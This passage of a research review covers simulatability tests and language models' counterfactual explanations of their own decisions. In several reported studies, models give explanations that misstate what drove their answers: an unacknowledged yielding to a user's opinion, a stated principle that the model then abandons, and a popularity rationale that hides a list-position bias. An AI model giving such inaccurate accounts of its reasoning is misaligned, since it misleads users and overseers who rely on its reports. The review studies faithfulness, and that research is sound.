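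They then compared these rates with those from 15 automated judges, including general language models and classifiers trained on each dataset. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The direction depended on the dataset. With one set of edits, people counted a changed label in 62% of film reviews and 100% of sentence pairs, while a BERT classifier counted 85% and 66%. (The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but that would give some judges rates above 100%.)

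Some of the gap may be noise, because the judges' main results came from a larger set of edits than the 45 that people saw. With 45 texts, chance can move a rate by up to about 14 points, which is unlikely to explain an average gap of almost 23 points.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts also poorly predicted its agreement with people on edited ones. BERT was 95% accurate on ordinary news stories but detected a label change in only 35% of one set of edited stories, compared with 80% for people. Independent language models not trained on the dataset agreed with people most often.

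A story about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson shows why people and programs disagree. A language model rewrote it to change its label from "sports" to "business", so that Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market. Readers may still call this a sports story if they know who Johnson is, or go by the financial words if they don't. An automated judge that wrote out its reasoning also had trouble reconciling Johnson with the financial words.

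The 22.78-point gap measures disagreement about the text's apparent label, not how well anyone understands a classifier. The instructions called the task a simulatability test, but participants saw only the texts and the possible labels, with no classifier outputs to study or predict. A participant could label all 15 of her texts as most readers would while knowing nothing about how BERT would label them. Wang and colleagues wanted edits for use as training data, so the correct label was the right thing to check. They note that an explanation must instead change the model's own output.

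Disagreement about apparent labels can still affect forecasts. If the baseball story were a test item, two participants who had learned the same things about the classifier could give different forecasts because only one of them follows baseball. Removing all such texts would be a mistake, though, because an explanation can add little when a text's label is obvious. Researchers could ask a separate group to give their own label for each edited text, then report forecasts separately for texts on which these readers agree with the classifier, disagree with it, or disagree with each other.

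### Simulators that already know the task

Language models cost little to use as forecasters, and in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on StrategyQA almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). But GPT-4 and the annotators were all judging what an explanation implied. When Hong and Roth asked for forecasts without that rule, the simulator and the participants gave the same yes/no answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

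*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Antonin Poché and colleagues, September 2026) repeats and extends ConSim, an automated test from 2025. In ConSim, a language model receives a description of a classification task, sometimes with 20 example texts, the classifier's labels and explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. This is forward simulation because the new texts are not edits of the examples. The explanations are word scores, written reasons or lists of concepts that the classifier appears to use, not counterfactual pairs.

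The classifier misclassifies half of the chosen texts, so a simulator that always gave the gold label would score 0.5. Yet the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations. Matching the classifier on every text it gets right earns a simulator only 0.5, so to reach 0.7 the simulator must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

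The simulators could not have learned those errors from the test. They probably misread some texts in the same way the classifier did, and some gold labels may be doubtful. Balancing the texts that the classifier labels correctly and incorrectly does not remove these shared mistakes.

Film reviews from IMDb produced the opposite result. The simulators gave the gold label more than 90% of the time without any examples, but matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of texts. They were judging the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. People can make the same mistake, as participants did when they judged reviews about chocolate bars by their own criteria.

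Explanations changed these results very little. With three of the four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), concept-based explanations mostly added one to three points. Written reasons did not reliably help any of the three, and word scores significantly helped only Qwen. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. An instruction to imitate the classifier even when the simulator's own answer would differ generally lowered Qwen's scores too.

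The small gains could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators did not use it. One comparison supports the second possibility. Two methods produced concept lists for a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. For dentists, one method's main concept included "Dentistry" and "teeth", while the other's consisted of academic terms such as "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as evidence against the label. Qwen averaged 0.712 with each method. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where simulators could not do as well from prior knowledge.

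Poché and colleagues do not claim that the explanations went unused. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without extended reasoning. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also have more prior knowledge of the task.

### Hidden class names and leaked answers

One variant of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" to stop simulators from relying on prior knowledge. A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means "surgeon".

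Poché and colleagues show that hiding the class names creates another shortcut. They added an empty explanation method, which names the predicted class as the concept behind the prediction. Its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.002 when the class names were visible. When they were hidden, it beat every other method, scoring 0.138 more than no explanation and 0.022 more than the best genuine method.

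The empty method gave the simulator the meaning of "Class_0", which was "surgeon", but no information about how the classifier chooses between surgeons and physicians. Methods could therefore rank higher in this test just because their explanations reveal what the labels mean. Removing the class names from the explanations would not prevent this, because words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S." also reveal which profession a label stands for. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty method in every such test, so that researchers can see how much of a method's score could come from this leakage.

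Counterfactual explanations would reveal the meaning of the class labels especially easily. If a simulator sees that "I liked the movie" is in Class_0 and "I hated the movie" is in Class_1, it can infer that Class_0 is positive. It could then label most reviews correctly without learning anything particular to the classifier. Ordinary labelled examples also reveal what the labels mean, but a pair that differs only in sentiment leaves less doubt. To find out what the edit itself adds, researchers would need a comparison group that sees two unrelated reviews, one from each class.

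### Help with the task or knowledge of the model

An explanation can also improve forecasts because it contains facts about the question. Hong and Roth's second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), tested this with models that answer questions about a short passage. After a model answers one question, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person, forecasts the model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth call the second question counterfactual, but they chose it at random from the other questions about the passage instead of editing the first question.

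The study compared the model's own reasons with feature attributions rewritten as sentences, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain part of the passage. The table shows the rise in the share of forecasts that exactly matched the model's answer, across three models and 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
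| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words within it | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Fluent wording did not help much. The rigid template that quoted a whole sentence did far better than GPT-4o-mini's smoother version. Step-by-step reasoning also did far better than a justification written afterwards, although the two had been about equally useful to simulators in the January experiment. The ranking of explanations evidently depends on both the task and the forecaster.

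Hong and Roth then gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to forecast a different model's answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for those of the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on whose reasoning it was. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped GPT-5-mini forecast that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Eastern office, but any careful reader of the passage would have noticed the omission.

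The remaining 6 points are better evidence of knowledge specific to Llama. The same check would be useful for counterfactual explanations of text classifiers. If pairs from one classifier improved forecasts of another classifier's labels just as much, people would have learned about the task, or about sentiment classifiers in general.

A further test replaced GPT-5-mini with a small model trained to imitate the model being explained. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved that training. For attributions in template form, the two predictors produced rankings that were weakly related or even opposite. An explanation that helps a reader immediately may do little for a learner who later has to predict without it. Similarly, participants in a study by Arora and colleagues lost the benefit of highlights once the highlights were removed.

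### Trained stand-ins for screening

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes a more modest case for automated forecasters. Human experiments are expensive, so researchers usually test only a few popular explanation methods. The paper proposes SimEvals, a procedure that uses a trained program to choose which methods to test in human experiments, not to replace those experiments.

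For forward simulation, researchers run the classifier on many inputs and pair each input with its explanation. For each explanation method, they train a separate model to predict the classifier's label from these pairs, then compare the models' accuracy on inputs not used in training. The method whose model is most accurate becomes a candidate for a human experiment. Chen and colleagues report that where the trained models' accuracy differed significantly between two explanations, people's accuracy showed a similar gap. They advise against reading much into small differences or treating a trained model's accuracy as an estimate of people's accuracy.

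A program trained from scratch starts without a language model's knowledge of film reviews. But it can learn to imitate the classifier from the inputs alone, so researchers also need to train one without explanations and compare the two. The program may also learn from thousands of examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16. If explanations don't help the program, they probably won't help people either, unless the explanations rely on background knowledge that the program lacks. Even when explanations do help the program, people may miss the information it uses.

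In the forward test of Chen and colleagues, the program receives an explanation of an input and has to predict the label of that same input. With only two classes, a counterfactual explanation would reveal this label, so the program would have to predict the label of a different edit instead.

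## Counterfactuals that language models write about their own decisions

A language model that classifies texts can also write counterfactual explanations of its own labels. Suppose it labels the review "slow but moving" positive, and a user asks what edit would have made the label negative. The model might suggest "slow but dull". This explanation is false if the model still labels the review positive when given the edited version. A search program checks for this by running the classifier on an edit before showing it, whereas a language model can suggest an edit without testing it.

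Many of the edits that McAleese and Keane got by prompting GPT-4-Turbo were also invalid, but GPT-4-Turbo was writing them for a separate classifier that it could not observe. A model that explains its own label also produced that label, so it might have access to more information about how the label was produced.

Researchers check a suggested edit by giving the model the edited text in a new conversation, without the original text or the request for an explanation. Otherwise the model's earlier answers can influence its new one. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied checks of this kind to counterfactuals and two other types of explanation. The results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

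Checking a counterfactual once may be inconclusive if the model's answers vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The two main experiments on self-written counterfactuals largely avoid this problem by using the model's most probable answer instead of sampling one.

### Measuring how far an edit overshoots

Validity is easy to check in a new conversation, but minimality is hard to check. To prove that an edit is the smallest possible, researchers would have to run the classifier on every smaller edit, and a sentence has far too many. Mayne and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using three small tables of data, with few enough rows to test them all. They turned each row into a sentence so that the models still read text.

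| Task | Features | Possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | age, education | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost over $1.5 million? | floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model labelled every input, so the researchers knew its complete decision boundary. For each input, the model then suggested a change meant to produce the other label. Validity is the share of these suggestions that changed the label.

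For minimality, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. The two most distant inputs are 1 apart. If $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the suggested one, and $z^*$ the nearest input with the other label, then

$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

For example, suppose a model labels a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet as costing less than $1.5 million. The nearest house that it would label as above that price differs only in area, at 5,000 square feet. Areas in the table range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance between the two houses is 2,000/9,500 divided by the number of features, four, or about 0.05. If the model's counterfactual is instead the largest house in the table, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000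 square feet, the distance is 0.64 and the excess distance is 0.59.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, models often gave valid ones that changed the input more than necessary. o3's suggestions were all valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above the threshold, it suggested the largest house in the table 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of suggestions exactly matched the nearest valid input.

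Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. On the income task, average validity across the seven models fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. The suggestions that worked were much closer to the boundary. For o3, the average excess distance dropped to 0.02 or less on every task, but only about 40% of its suggestions changed the label. Exact matches rose to 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

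The pattern held under several changes to the test. With Llama 3.3 70B on house prices, validity fell from 100% to between 12% and 15% under all four distance measures. Rewording each request in twenty ways made little difference.

### How each failure misleads a forecast

The experiment did not test whether people or simulators could predict the model's decisions, so any effect on users is an inference, but the invented house makes the likely effect fairly clear. A user who sees the largest house in the table learns that the model considers a mansion expensive, which she could have guessed. If she also assumes that the suggestion is close to the minimum, she will expect the model to value a 6,000-square-foot version of the original house below $1.5 million. She will be wrong about that house and about many others between the real boundary and the mansion.

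If the model makes too small a change, the user's errors fall on the other side of the boundary. If it writes that 3,500 square feet would have been enough, the user will expect the higher label at 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 square feet, but the model will give the lower one each time. This failure is worse in one respect because the explanation itself is false, whereas an explanation that overshoots is true and misleads the user only if they read more into it.

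Both failures can also occur with film reviews. A model can rewrite mild praise as a furious rant, from which the user can't learn how it would label reviews in between. Or it can replace "great" with "good" and wrongly predict that its label would change, which leads the user to underestimate how much criticism a review can contain and still be labeled positive.

The further a false suggestion falls short of the boundary, the more forecasts it can make wrong. In the example, a claim that 4,500 square feet would be enough would make only one of the three forecasts wrong. Excess distance does not measure this shortfall because Mayne and colleagues average it over valid suggestions only, which they mention as a limitation.

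A provider could repair many of these explanations by running the model again. It could start from a valid suggestion that changes too much, undo the changes one at a time, and keep each reversal that preserves the new label. For the mansion, this would restore the original numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, then reduce the area to 5,000 square feet. For a rewritten review, it would put back original words in the same way. The result would be true and much closer to the original, but it would be an ordinary searched counterfactual, produced by the search rather than by any information the model had about itself.

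### Why the models miss their own boundary

Mayne and colleagues' test with 50 wordings showed that an unstable boundary explains few of the failures. Poor arithmetic explains some of them at most. When asked to pick the nearest of four houses, models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. The two DeepSeek models and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were right at least 98% of the time but had no clear advantage in writing counterfactuals.

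The larger DeepSeek model's written reasoning suggests a better explanation. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of this reasoning from the house task. The model compared several candidate changes and calculated their distances correctly, but it described the classifier as a separate system it couldn't inspect. It never tried to predict its own answer. When they instructed it to do so for each candidate, validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and many of the predictions they checked were wrong.

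They suggest that ordinary training does not encourage this skill because it never rewards a model for correctly predicting its own answers in a separate conversation. All seven models date from before mid-2025, so newer ones may do better. However, the more capable of the seven were not clearly better at the task, so greater general ability may not be enough.

### Film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences

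Validity looks better on real text classification tasks. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six datasets. Three of these involve text classification: one-sentence film reviews, finance tweets with three possible labels, and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model has to judge. Each model labelled a text, then revised it to obtain a different label, which the researchers had picked at random. A revision counts as valid only if it gets that target label.

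The researchers checked each revision twice. In the first check, the model received only the revised text. In the second, the conversation still included the original text, the model's first answer and the request for a revision. The table gives the percentage of valid revisions in the first check, then in the second.

| Model | Film reviews | Financial tweets | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
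| Llama 3.1 8B | 42, then 32 | 65, then 35 | 61, then 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94, then 86 | 88, then 71 | 87, then 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 84, then 82 | 82, then 94 | 58, then 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98, then 99 | 82, then 100 | 84, then 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98, then 100 | 86, then 97 | 91, then 91 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99, then 99 | 75, then 92 | 23, then 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92, then 54 | 77, then 96 | 72, then 95 |

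Both checks use the same revised text, so a model that based its classification only on the text would get the same score in each. DeepSeek-R1's score instead fell by 38 points on film reviews and rose by 19 on tweets. The model may sometimes repeat its first answer and sometimes give the label it was asked to produce, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Testing an explanation with a follow-up question in the same chat can mislead users. On the tweets, Mistral Small would confirm every one of its revisions in that chat, although 18% of them fail when the model is given the revised tweet on its own. A user who wants to predict how the model will label the next tweet needs the result from a new conversation.

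Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid revisions more often than larger ones, but their figures only partly support this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher rate of valid revisions than the 8-billion-parameter one on all six datasets when the model saw only the revised text.

High validity on film reviews came with large edits. The average edit distance of valid revisions ranged from 42% to 80% of the longer text's length, depending on the model. The reviews are single sentences, so even a few new words make up a large share of the text. But Gemma 2 27B's average of 72% is close to writing a new review, and a user learns little from that, as in the mansion example.

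The researchers also asked each model to name the words responsible for its label and then change only those words. On film reviews, five of the seven models then made smaller edits and produced fewer valid ones. Gemma 2 27B's edit distance fell from 72% to 30% and its validity from 99% to 86%. This trade-off resembles the one Mayne and colleagues found on tabular data but is much milder. On sentence pairs, the same instruction made several models' edits larger.

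All of these measures are automatic. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds one based on human judgement, the overlap between the edited words and the words that people marked as reasons for a label. This overlap can show whether an edit looks sensible to a reader. But if a model relies on an odd word, its counterfactual should change that word, even if no annotator would have marked it.

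### Explanations that improve a simulator's forecasts

A model that can't find its own decision boundary may still describe roughly how it decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne was also the first author of the 2025 study. The models answered yes/no questions about people described in a sentence or two, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers in free text without having to suggest a counterfactual.

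Simulators then predicted each model's answer about a similar person who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. This person came from the same real dataset, so the comparison involved no strange or impossible edits. A seventh task used moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. Because a simulator that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also report the gain as a share of what was possible:

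$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the simulators' accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the NSG is one third. The 18 models had NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%.

This result is compatible with the failures on house prices. A simulator can infer from "I think the price is low mainly because the house is small" that extra floor area matters more than an extra bathroom. That is often enough to improve a forecast, even without knowing where the boundary lies. A self-written counterfactual has to specify an exact point, so it can be wrong even when the model's account of what matters is right.

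Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five simulators to the wrong forecast. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle implied that it would continue again.

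A user who only wants to predict a model's behavior would also have done almost as well with a plausible explanation from a different model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The NSG, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so about nine tenths of the gain remained. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

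Every forecast in the study came from a language model, so it doesn't show how much people would gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that models' explanations of their own answers helped both people and simulators, but that the measured benefit depended on who was forecasting.

### Training a model to report what influenced it

Special training might give models a reason to predict themselves, if ordinary training does not. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning lets a simulator forecast its answer to a second, related question. If the forecast is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with a limit of ten rewrites. They then train the model on the successful versions and penalize it for the unsuccessful ones.

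The method works well when researchers plant a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the second question is the same one without the cue. Before training, a model asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut agreed with the user's stated opinion without giving it as a reason. After training, it wrote that the act was wrong but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, simulators detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer before the model was trained. After training, they detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

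Simulators' accuracy rose by only about 2 points on more general second questions written by a language model. In two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, since simulators that did not see the reasoning also improved. On the sentence-pair task, the accuracy gained from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Neither learning to report cues nor learning to handle general questions helped with the other.

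The planted cue is much easier to explain than a text classifier's decision. The model has to report only one influence, of a familiar kind, and the test always removes that influence. An edited test input for a text classifier can change any word, so an explanation that describes one influence perfectly may be irrelevant to the user's next prediction.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for training material in ordinary use instead. Their program runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations, and picks out surprising behaviour. A second language model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice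 to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the program moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

The researchers used these records to train models in two ways. In the first, a model reads its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. In the second, it writes a report on why it behaved as it did, listing each cause with an edit that demonstrates it, followed by rejected causes and the edits that had no effect. This second method uses tens of thousands of tested examples to teach a model to write counterfactuals about itself.

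Training on yes/no questions taught Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to forecast their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could from reading the same conversations. But they did not seem to be relying on introspection. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same records of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, forecast Qwen as well as Qwen forecast itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed. This result conflicts with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, although the tasks and tests were different.

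### Why better simulators did worse

Training on written reports had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues gave the reports to five simulator models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and asked them to forecast the effects of edits to the prompt. Reports from the untrained models made no difference, while those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators and hurt the strongest.

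The trained models wrote confident reports with specific edits, and many of the claims were wrong. Suppose a report points to the right forecast 65% of the time. If simulators always follow the report, one that is right 55% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points, while one that is right 75% of the time loses 10. The stronger simulator can benefit only if it can tell which reports to ignore, which is difficult because a detailed false report has few signs that it is false.

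A report can be specific and still carry almost no information, as a test with users' opinions shows. After training on reports, Qwen3-8B cited the user's stated opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not. A separate copy, trained on yes/no questions, predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the first group and 9% of the second. The records evidently contained enough information to teach the model the difference, but the written explanations did not reflect it. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the first group and 31% of the second.

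Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the tasks differ. A yes/no decision about a patient with a few listed features has few possible causes, whereas behaviour in a long conversation can have many, and their program is designed to select behaviour that is hard to explain. Classifying a film review probably falls between the two, since there are few possible labels but many words that could affect the choice.

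All the readers of these reports were language models, so it is unclear whether people would respond like the weak simulators or the strong ones. Unlike the simulators, a person with access to the model could test each cause in a report by running the edit that comes with it. If the behaviour doesn't change, she can discard that cause before using it in a forecast.
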